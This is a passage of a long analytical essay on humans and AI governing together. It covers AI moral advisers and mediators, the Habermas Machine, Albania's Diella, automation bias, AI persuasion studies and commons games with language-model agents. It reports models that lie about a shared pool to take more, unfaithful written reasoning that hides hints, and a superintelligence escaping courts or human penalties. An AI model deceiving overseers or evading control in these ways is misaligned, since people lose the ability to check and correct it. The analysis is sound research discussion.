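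A shopper might tell the adviser that she cares about local jobs but cares more about animal suffering. The adviser would find out how nearby farms treat their animals and whom they employ, then recommend where to buy meat or suggest not buying any. She could reject the advice or revise her principles after seeing what they implied.

Most people's principles are too vague to settle hard cases, so the adviser would have to fill gaps. If it asked the shopper how many jobs would justify one caged hen, she might invent a number on the spot, and different wording might have produced a different number. An adviser could use its questions to steer her while appearing to follow her values. It would also help bigots apply their prejudices more consistently, unless its makers added moral limits of their own. Landes, Francis and Everett reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*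 (2026) that people let such advice influence them.

A personal adviser cannot settle a disagreement between two users with different principles. That requires some kind of mediator.

### The Habermas Machine

Amodei, who rejects government by AI, suggested in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could gather citizens' opinions, help them resolve conflicts and look for compromises, as he recalled in the post that NDTV Profit reproduced. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system of this kind. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works as follows:

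1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. The machine repeats the process to produce several finalists.
4. The people rank the finalists themselves, and the same rule picks the group's statement.
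5. Each person privately criticises the statement. The machine drafts revised versions, and the group votes again.
6. Each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, prevents nearly identical drafts from splitting their supporters' votes and letting a less popular draft win.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited through an online platform. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's in 56% of comparisons. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but the researchers still found that participants endorsed them more strongly after adjusting for length.

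The mediators were amateurs with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine is better than a professional. They also could not revise their statements after criticism. Revision helps, since participants preferred the machine's revised statements to its originals in 64% to 68% of final choices.

Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's abstract nevertheless claims that the machine's statements were seen as fairer, perhaps because the judges thought they were less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion.

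The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so an 80% to 20% split scores 60 points and an even split scores 0. Scores rose by about eight points on average after mediation. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous on which side to take rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Scores did not change in 75 other groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

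This effect may come from mediation in general rather than from AI, because the researchers saw a similar convergence in rounds where people preferred the human mediator's statement. Participants also reported no change in their views in about 60% of rounds.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. They had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36, more than their share, in those the machine revised after they had criticised a draft. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

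The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. They found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But if a few rounds of mediation can shift support by 15 percentage points, a mediator with a hidden aim could have considerable influence.

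The machine cannot check facts or keep a discussion on topic, so it may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. The assembly also skipped the stage in which citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts.

### Later tests of AI mediation

Konya et al. (2025) used a related method with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war in Gaza. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. The conflict is a harder test of such methods than British tax policy, although the peacebuilders had already chosen to look for common ground.

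Evidence on how the Habermas Machine gets its results is mixed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) credits most of its success to the simulated election (the predicted rankings and the voting rule). If so, having more drafts to choose from should improve the results. But in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), a version of the method showed no clear improvement as the number of drafts rose from 1 to 50. That experiment used a small general-purpose model and computer-generated scores instead of scores from human participants, so it is weak evidence against the original system.

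Other critics dispute the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of what to maximise already contains a theory of democracy. Both are right that somebody has to make this choice. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a rule that would let a minority of, say, 30% avoid the statements it dislikes most. A designer could therefore change the outcome by changing the rule, even if nobody's opinion changed.

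People may also refuse to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found them less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they already distrusted AI (discussed in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, 2026). If sceptics stay away, the AI mediator will find common ground only among its supporters.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, asks whether agreement reflects shared reasoning. He uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares how similar people's reasons are with how similar their preferred policies are:

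DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two similarities, over all pairs of people)

If two people's reasons correlate at 0.8 and their policy rankings also correlate at 0.8, the gap is 0 and the index is 1. If their policy rankings correlate at 0.8 but their reasons at only 0.1, the gap is 0.7 and the index falls to −0.4. In the second case, they agree on what to do but lack a shared understanding of why. People's preference for a group statement cannot show whether they share that understanding, since they may just like its wording.

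Flechtner ran 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents. The discussions were as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the index rose only slightly, and mostly on the less ethically contested topics. The agents' views began about a third as diverse as those in human assemblies and moved apart during discussion, whereas humans' views usually move closer together. These results are stronger evidence against letting AIs deliberate in people's place, as in Alexander's Parliament of Angels, than against having an AI mediate between humans.

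### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama made Diella, until then an AI chatbot that helped people obtain official documents online, a minister of state. Pérez (2026) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the country's information-society agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Greek site Reporter.gr, Rama said that Diella would award all public contracts and make tenders "100% free of corruption", but the government had given no details of human oversight or protection against manipulation.

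The title "minister" suggests more power than the law gives the software. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he answers for what it does. Voters, parliament and the courts can't hold software responsible, but voters and parliament can remove Rama, and a court can hear a case against his government.

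*Ta Nea*'s *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama's argument that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. This is an advantage in a small country where officials and bidders are often related. But people still write the conditions of each tender. An official could require ten years' experience with equipment that only his cousin's company uses, and a program that can't be bribed would still award that company the contract.

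By September 2026, the agency that built Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for the diversion of funds. The investigation concerns alleged human misconduct and does not show that the software made corrupt decisions.

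Diella's appearance is also in dispute. The actress Anila Bisha, who provided its face and voice, says she agreed to their use only on the government's website, under a contract that expired at the end of 2025. She is seeking €1 million. In early 2026, a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case continue. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama was still defending Diella at the United Nations on 25 September 2026, though as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, which is a more modest purpose than awarding every contract.

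### From advising to acting

A politician chose to promote Diella, but the writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that useful advisers tend to become agents even without such a decision. One reason is that an AI that acts on its own conclusions is faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person. Another is that it can learn more by choosing its own experiments. Competition strengthens this tendency, but it would exist even in an organisation with no rivals.

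Suppose an AI recommends decisions on 600 benefit claims a day, and a careful review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours, so the office would need thirteen officials working eight-hour days. If it employs only one, she has 48 seconds for each claim. She still signs every decision, but she can't have reviewed most of them carefully.

Deliberation is also limited by people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save time for human mediators but not for participants, who must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on the participants' behalf.

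People also rely too much on automated advice when they do have time to check it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight and told them, correctly, that the gauges were always accurate. Students with an automated aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without the aid noticed 97% of the same events.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

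Other experiments have found the opposite tendency. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) showed that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them. This tendency offers little protection against a superintelligent adviser, whose visible mistakes would be rare. The more often it was right, the more reasonable it would be for people to stop checking its advice, which would make them less likely to catch a mistake.

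### Persuasion

An adviser can also influence people who do examine its arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom discussed British policy questions in writing with a human or an AI, without being told which. The researchers measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after each conversation, and compared the change with the effect of a chat on an unrelated topic.

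| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

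The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, which an honest adviser would not try to do. But in the policy conversations it tried to do so by providing information, as an adviser would. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier research that likewise found factual detail more important than tailoring a message to its reader. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

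False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people felt the persuader had lied. An AI adviser could therefore mislead people without losing their trust.

The effects also faded over the next five to ten months, with the AI's effect on opinions falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect becoming undetectable. That would ease worries about a single conversation with a chatbot, but it matters less for a government that consults an AI every day or has to make an irreversible decision straight after the advice. The experiments involved strangers and written conversations, so a trusted friend might do better against an AI than a debater did.

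### Competing advisers, published reasoning and vetoes

One reply is to consult several advisers and let them criticise one another. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes a formal version in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human picks the winner. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested it with questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without help.

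Those debaters could quote passages that the software verified, so a judge could see that a quotation was real. A judge would have no such check in a dispute about the effects of a new technology over fifty years. For debate to work against a much cleverer adviser, at least one rival must notice the adviser's error, gain by exposing it and explain it in terms that humans understand. The rivals must also not cooperate against their audience. Buying advisers from different companies would help less than it seems if they begin with similar views, as Flechtner's agents did.

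Another reply is to make advisers publish their reasoning. People could then check each step, or ask independent experts to check it, as mathematicians do with a proof. This works only if the published reasoning is what actually led to the advice. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave AI models hints to the answers of test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Later models may disclose more, but a clever adviser that knew people were reading its reasoning could write it to please them. Some accurate predictions may also rest on too many small correlations for anyone to follow, as in the maternity ward case.

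Finally, humans could keep a veto. A veto is useful when people can recognise a bad proposal, but it gives them less control than the power to write proposals. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed this in 1978. Suppose a town's voters want to spend £50 million on schools, and will get a budget of £20 million if they reject the proposal. They would accept any budget between £20 million and £80 million, because it would be closer to £50 million than £20 million is. A proposer that wants £80 million can therefore get almost all of it with the voters' consent and without lying to them.

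An AI that drafted every policy would have the proposer's advantage of choosing which options people consider. For their veto to be effective, people would need the power to demand other options and an acceptable fallback if they rejected them all. They would also need enough time and independent knowledge to judge a proposal, and the means to carry on without the AI if they dismissed it. Governments could preserve some of this ability by having officials regularly decide cases without AI, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand.

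## Proposals in which AI helps humans sustain shared resources

Shared governance can also mean that humans and AI look after a commons together. Social scientists had argued about human commons for decades before anyone proposed this, and they too disagreed about whether people need a ruler to keep them from ruining what they share.

### How a commons collapses

Suppose five people fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they fish, and then the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. If each person takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so the fishing can continue indefinitely. If each takes 12, 40 remain and grow to only 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month they try to catch 60 tonnes again and empty the lake.

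People can understand this and still overfish. If one of the five takes 12 tonnes while the others take 10 each, she gains 2 tonnes at once. The lake then holds 96 tonnes the next month instead of 100, but she bears only a fifth of that immediate loss, or 0.8 tonnes.

The lake does not recover by itself if she goes back to 10 tonnes. With everyone taking 10, the shortfall doubles each month, from 4 tonnes to 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the fish run out in the sixth month. To repair the damage, the group would have to notice it and take only 46 tonnes in the second month. A fixed quota is therefore not enough. Somebody has to measure the stock, and everybody has to take less when it falls.

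The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, described the same problem on a pasture open to all, where each herdsman gains by adding cattle until the herds ruin the land. His two remedies were private ownership, which makes an owner who overgrazes a field bear the whole loss, and coercion through laws and taxes. In 1968 he recommended only coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to, but ten years later he wrote that a crowded world needed a Leviathan, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful sovereign. Bostrom's singleton would be a ruler of this kind for the whole world. Private ownership works badly for resources that nobody can fence, such as migrating fish or the atmosphere, so for these Hardin's argument points towards a ruler.

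### Commons that users govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that people often need neither remedy. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations, in some cases for centuries. Hardin's herdsmen act separately, but real users can talk, make rules, watch one another and punish cheats. Ostrom looked for specific rules that all the successful groups shared and found none, because a rule that suited one valley failed in another. She did find eight more general features, which she called design principles:

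1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules fit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow if a user keeps breaking the rules.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
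7. The government respects the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where a resource is part of a larger system, local groups belong to larger ones that manage the whole.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed about 100 studies that tested the principles, and about two-thirds supported them. Shui Yan Tang compared irrigation systems and found that over 70% of farmer-run systems performed well, compared with about 40% of government-run ones. Farmers may have organised themselves mainly where water was easy to share, so the comparison does not prove that they manage water better. Ostrom also found that Hardin's prediction held in laboratory games between strangers who could not communicate.

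Her work is the main evidence from social science for a path between dictatorship and collapse. It shows that such a path exists for humans, who usually need their neighbours and have roughly similar abilities. An AI could join them as another user of the resource, or as a manager that helps to run it but has no use for it.

### An AI that divides the resource

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained an AI manager for a game with four human players. It works as follows:

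1. A common pool starts at its maximum of 200 units.
2. In each round, an allocator decides how much of the pool to give each player. It may give some players nothing.
3. Each player keeps part of the allocation and returns the rest to the pool, where it grows by 40%.
4. The game ends early if the pool runs out.

If the allocator gives every player 50 units, the players can refill the pool by each returning about 36 and keeping 14, since 4 × 35.7 × 1.4 is about 200. A player who keeps all 50 does better in that round, but the others must then return more to refill the pool.

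The researchers compared the AI with three hand-written rules, all versions of one formula:

player's allocation = w × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − w) × pool × (player's last return ÷ everyone's last returns)

The parameter w determines how the resource is allocated. When w is 1, every player receives the same amount, so free riders lose nothing. When w is 0, allocations are proportional to returns, so a player who once returns nothing never receives anything again. The mixed rule uses a w of 0.5.

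To train the AI, the researchers recorded several hundred human games and built neural networks that imitated the players. The AI then practised on these simulated players and was rewarded according to the total the four players kept. Finally, 640 new people played in groups of four, with 40 groups under each allocator.

| Allocator | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still active |
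|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| AI | 65% | About 36% |

Players kept about 150% more under the AI than under the proportional rule, the most productive of the other three, and shared it more evenly. The AI had a smaller advantage in keeping everyone in the game, leading the mixed rule by about two games in 40.

The AI gave more to players who returned more when the pool was low, and gave more equal amounts when the pool was nearly full. It often cut off free riders for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. This resembles Ostrom's fifth principle, because the AI did not permanently exclude players for a single offence.

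The study's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), also describes a simple rule that copies this behaviour. It uses the same formula but sets w at (pool ÷ 200)²². With 180 units in the pool, only about 10% of the allocation is divided equally, and with 198 units, about 80% is. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the AI, and their earnings were more equal. Players later earned more under a retrained AI than under the simple rule, but their earnings were less equal. They still preferred the simple rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand.

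That result is more useful for shared governance than the AI's own success, because people can read the rule, argue about it, vote on it and apply it with a calculator after they switch the AI off. Koster and colleagues hope that such work will inform human policymakers rather than replace them. In the experiments, however, the allocator acted as a benevolent dictator, and the players could not talk to one another, change the rules or appeal. Excluded players also lost only part of a bonus payment, whereas a fishing family may not survive five months without fish. Many real commons also have no central pool to divide. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines whether a learned policy can work when people exchange resources only with their neighbours.

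### Language models as users

An AI that uses a shared resource has the same incentive to overuse it as the fishers do. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share the lake described above for twelve months. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river but keep the same arithmetic. Each month, every copy privately chooses how much to take, and then all five talk.

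Eight of the thirteen models in the main comparison exhausted the resource in every run. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in 53.3% of runs, and adding a selfish newcomer reduced this to 33.3%. Communication helped, since groups that could not talk overused the resource by 22%. When models were reminded that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of greed.

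The models tested in GovSim are now obsolete, and later failures need a different explanation. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model shared a renewable pool for twelve rounds. In some games all four were equal, while in others one copy chose last, after seeing what the rest had taken. This copy was either a "boss", which had the same limit as the others, or a "king", which could take everything that remained. Some kings also announced the size of the pool to the others and could lie about it.

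| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. With so few runs, small differences mean little, but GPT-5's fall from 100% to 0% is hard to attribute to chance.

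Poor arithmetic does not explain these collapses. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount on all 50 questions of a separate test, yet its kings emptied the pool within a round or two. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) similarly cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. The models were also not just acting out the word "king", since the results barely changed when Borah replaced the titles with neutral letters for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

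Like its kings, GPT-5's weaker players overused the pool. They took more than a fair share in about 64% of their decisions under a king, compared with 8% under a boss. In their written reasoning, they often treated restraint as pointless when the king could take whatever they left. Kings who could lie did so in 94% of rounds, usually by understating the size of the pool so that the others would take less.

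Borah based the game on an experiment by James Cox, Ostrom and James Walker (2011), in which 280 people played a single round in groups of four. There too, the power to take everything that remained was enough to undermine cooperation. Unchecked power therefore endangers a commons whether a human or an AI holds it, although GPT-4o's honest kings show that collapse is not inevitable.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let AI agents govern themselves in groups of five that shared a lake. Each agent needed 7 tonnes of fish a round. The agents wrote laws as short computer programs, which software tested before the group voted on them. The experiment used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with laws lasted twelve rounds without any member starving, compared with 52.5%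 of groups without laws. This fits Ostrom's findings, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Laws helped much less in a lake that shrank until its sustainable catch was 28 tonnes, enough for only four members. Groups without laws never succeeded there, and groups with laws succeeded in 2.5% of runs. Members often proposed to expel someone but rarely passed the proposal. Rehm then tested three changes, with 40 runs each:

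| Change | Runs in which nobody starved |
|---|---|
| One member can pass laws alone | 15% |
| Members reason at greater length | 27.5% |
| The group starts with a reserve of 100 units | 27.5% |

The increase from 2.5% to 15% under the dictator could still be due to chance. Ten of the eleven groups that succeeded with a reserve kept all five members, because they shared out the stored food instead of expelling anyone. So the experiment gives no reason to prefer a dictator to a well-stocked food reserve.

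The wording of proposals also mattered. Members passed the same expulsion law 8% of the time when the ballot named someone who would be expelled immediately, but 55% of the time when the expulsion came later. An AI that drafted the rules for a real commons could exploit a similar weakness in human voters.

AI agents that share a resource can sometimes coordinate without talking. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) taught agents to infer a division of labour from their surroundings and assigned roles, which raised their total harvest in GovSim from 207 to 400. The method relies on the agents reasoning alike, so that they all arrive at the same division. Humans and a superintelligence would not reason alike, so they would have to negotiate.

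Neither Borah nor Rehm tested the strongest models of late 2026 or had humans and AIs draw on the same resource. Piatti and colleagues suggested adding humans to GovSim as a next step.

### Whether machines and humans need the same Earth

James Lovelock, who proposed that living things help to keep the Earth habitable, expected machines to cooperate with them. His argument in *Novacene* (2019) runs roughly as follows:

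1. The Sun is slowly growing hotter.
2. Living things keep the Earth cooler, partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air.
3. Intelligent machines would also fail if the Earth became too hot.
4. Therefore they would have a reason to preserve the living things that cool it.

This argument, unlike one based on human labour, would still apply if robots could do every job. But it gives machines much more reason to protect plants, algae and microbes than people, because humans do little to cool the planet and are currently heating it. Lovelock thought the machines might regard humans much as humans regard plants.

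Even if humans and machines both need a cool planet, they may not need it equally cool. Manufacturers commonly rate industrial electronics for temperatures up to 85 °C, while even a healthy person would die within hours at 35 °C in fully humid air. Machines also don't need crops, drinking water or oxygen, and drier air with less oxygen would slow their corrosion. They could therefore keep the Earth within their own limits even as conditions on it killed every human. The Sun's warming will also take hundreds of millions of years to matter, which gives a superintelligence plenty of time to build a sunshade or leave.

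On shorter timescales, humans and AI may compete for the same electricity and land. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that data centres used 21% of the country's metered electricity in 2023, up from 5% in 2015. In Prince William County, Virginia, residents went to court to stop a data-centre complex planned for about 2,100 acres beside a Civil War battlefield. People own these data centres, so the disputes are between people, and courts and regulators can settle them. If a superintelligence controlled its own data centres, the conflict over resources would be the same, but the superintelligence might not have to obey any court.

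### Ostrom's principles with a superintelligence among the users

Suppose a superintelligence and a human population share the Earth's energy, land and water. Some of Ostrom's principles would survive better than others.

| Principle | What a superintelligence would change | Would it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | It could copy itself a million times and claim a share for each copy, so the rules would have to count all copies as one user | Partly |
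| Rules that fit local conditions | It could measure groundwater or fish stocks better than people can and adjust quotas every day | Yes, perhaps better than now |
| Users help make the rules | People could still vote, but it could choose the options and win the arguments | Partly |
| Monitors answer to users | People might not know what it takes, or whom the monitoring software serves | Only where people can check for themselves |
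| Penalties that grow | People could punish it only by withholding something it needs | Only while it needs them |
| Quick, cheap settlement of disputes | It could mediate between people, but nobody could enforce a ruling against it | Only between people |
| Respect for the users' right to make rules | It would be strong enough to overrule them, as a government can overrule a village | Only if it chose to respect them |
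| Local groups within larger ones | Villages could manage their own wells, but no higher body could restrain it | Partly |

Most of the failures occur because Ostrom's principles assume that the users, or a government above them, can make any one user obey. The principles work well when AI is a manager that people can dismiss, but much less well when it is a user that people cannot restrain.

Monitoring is the easier of the two central problems because people can watch the resource instead of the AI. If the superintelligence takes 12 tonnes from the lake and reports 10, people who count the fish themselves will find 96 tonnes the next month instead of 100. But fish stocks also vary with the weather, so people might blame the weather for a 4-tonne shortfall. Larger thefts would be easier to detect, provided people kept instruments the AI could not tamper with.

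Penalties are harder to impose. If monitors catch half of all cheating, a user who gains 2 tonnes by cheating will be deterred only if they expect to lose more than 4 tonnes when caught. A fishing village can impose such a loss by refusing to let a cheat use the harbour. To penalise a superintelligence, people could cut off its electricity, but only if they still controlled the power stations and it could not stop them.

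Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner (1993) studied a human commons with a similar imbalance. On irrigation canals in Nepal, farmers near the head can take water before it reaches farmers at the tail. On many canals, the head farmers left enough water for the tail farmers because floods regularly destroyed their simple dams and they needed the tail farmers' labour to rebuild them. Where outside agencies had built permanent dams, the head farmers needed less help, and the tail farmers tended to get a smaller share of the water. Robots that could build and repair power stations would similarly reduce a superintelligence's need for human help, and so its incentive to share resources with humans.

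Humans could instead divide the resources, which is Hardin's other remedy, for example by keeping farmland and fresh water for themselves and leaving deserts or space to the AI. This would make monitoring simpler, since a data centre built on farmland is easier to detect than 2 missing tonnes of fish. But property protects its owner only if someone can remove trespassers, so humans would need as much power over the AI to enforce the boundary as they would to enforce a penalty.

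## Whether survival under AI rule is better than extinction, and what risk is worth taking

Most people who discuss these outcomes, including the laboratory employee who spoke to Teslo, think that life under a benevolent AI would be better than extinction. People under an AI ruler could still fall in love, bring up children and make music. They would lack self-government, which is important, but their lives could still be well worth living. Survivors might also regain control someday, which extinction would make impossible. Even Zhou, who refuses to consent to AI rule, hopes that the AI will eventually return control to humans.

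Experts who disagree about the danger seem to share this view of extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to identify the premises behind 209 conclusions about existential risk in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both treat extinction as unacceptable. This is only modest evidence of agreement, because the guests on one podcast may not be typical and the models often had to infer values that the guests left unstated.

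How much risk to take depends on how good or bad each outcome is, not just on how the outcomes rank. Someone who thinks AI rule is nearly ideal has reason to accept a larger risk of extinction to get it than someone who thinks it is barely tolerable. Some people also reject the ranking.

### Regimes worse than extinction

Some terminally ill people choose death over severe and lasting pain. If an AI kept billions of people in such pain and prevented them from dying, their lives could be worse than no lives at all. Researchers call outcomes with suffering on a vast scale s-risks (suffering risks). Even an AI that was not cruel might keep people alive in agony if its only goal was to make every life as long as possible. Like other singletons, such a regime might last forever.

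*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) counts permanent human disempowerment as "doom" alongside extinction. Both are irreversible, so it makes sense to group them when asking how much to spend on prevention. But the grouping leaves out whether survivors would want to go on living. Many people in Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario might, while people in constant agony might not.

An attempt to build a benevolent AI ruler could produce a regime of torture instead. This risk is a reason to be careful about making the attempt, but it is not an objection to benevolent AI rule itself, because a regime of torture would not be benevolent.

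### Extinction with worthy successors

Some successionists would accept human extinction, or even welcome it, if better beings took over. The philosopher Derek Shiller defended this view in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). In outline, he argues as follows:

1. If people can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so.
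2. People may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including beings whose lives would be better than human lives.
3. The Earth's resources would do more good if they supported those beings instead of humans.
4. Therefore humans should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet to their successors.

Ginevra Lily Davis states the idea more grandly in her essay *The Silicon Man*. Teslo quotes her as writing that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Elon Musk has also used this image, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Teslo takes this to mean that he has accepted humanity's replacement, although his words do not say that humans must disappear. Teslo has overheard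 people in San Francisco say that human extinction would be fine if something better followed, but she does not think the view is common.

The best argument for accepting AI as humanity's successor is that people already accept great changes in their descendants. Someone who lived a million years ago might have found modern humans very strange, yet few people regret that humans changed. If love, curiosity and joy are what make human life valuable, it is hard to see why they should matter only in biological bodies.

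One objection to Shiller's conclusion is that humans have not consented to being replaced. Replacement would not require killing anyone, since a generation could choose to have no children, but every couple on Earth would have to agree. Forcing unwilling couples to have no children would take away one of the most important choices in their lives. An AI that killed everyone without their consent would do something worse.

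Replacement would also harm people already alive. If an AI killed eight billion people, they would lose the rest of their lives. Voluntary childlessness would be gentler, but Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that many activities, such as cancer research, would seem pointless to people who knew that humanity would soon die out. Successors might preserve the point of some work, such as mathematics, but not of cancer research, because they would have no use for a cure.

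The successors might also not experience anything. A machine might write a moving love poem without feeling love, and there is no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. If there were a 50% chance that the successors felt nothing, their lives, if they did have experiences, would have to be at least twice as good as human lives to make the exchange worthwhile on average. Humans could not reverse the exchange if it turned out to be a mistake.

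In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira accepts a non-human future in principle, but he thinks people who welcome successors tend to end up endorsing whatever wins, however worthless. His opponent, lumpenspace, who advocates faster AI development, puts the chance that no biological humans will remain at about 30%, perhaps within two generations. He replies to Shapira that more intelligent beings increasingly want more intelligence, so they would not waste the universe on something boring like paperclips. Even if he is right, such beings might not be kind or happy.

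Shiller's argument avoids this problem by assuming that people can choose their successors' traits. If MIRI is right that developers cannot reliably choose an AI's goals, an AI that escaped their control would probably not be a worthy successor. The argument also assumes that humans and their successors must compete for one planet. If the successors could live in space, they could have good lives without humans dying out.

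### Extinction from other causes

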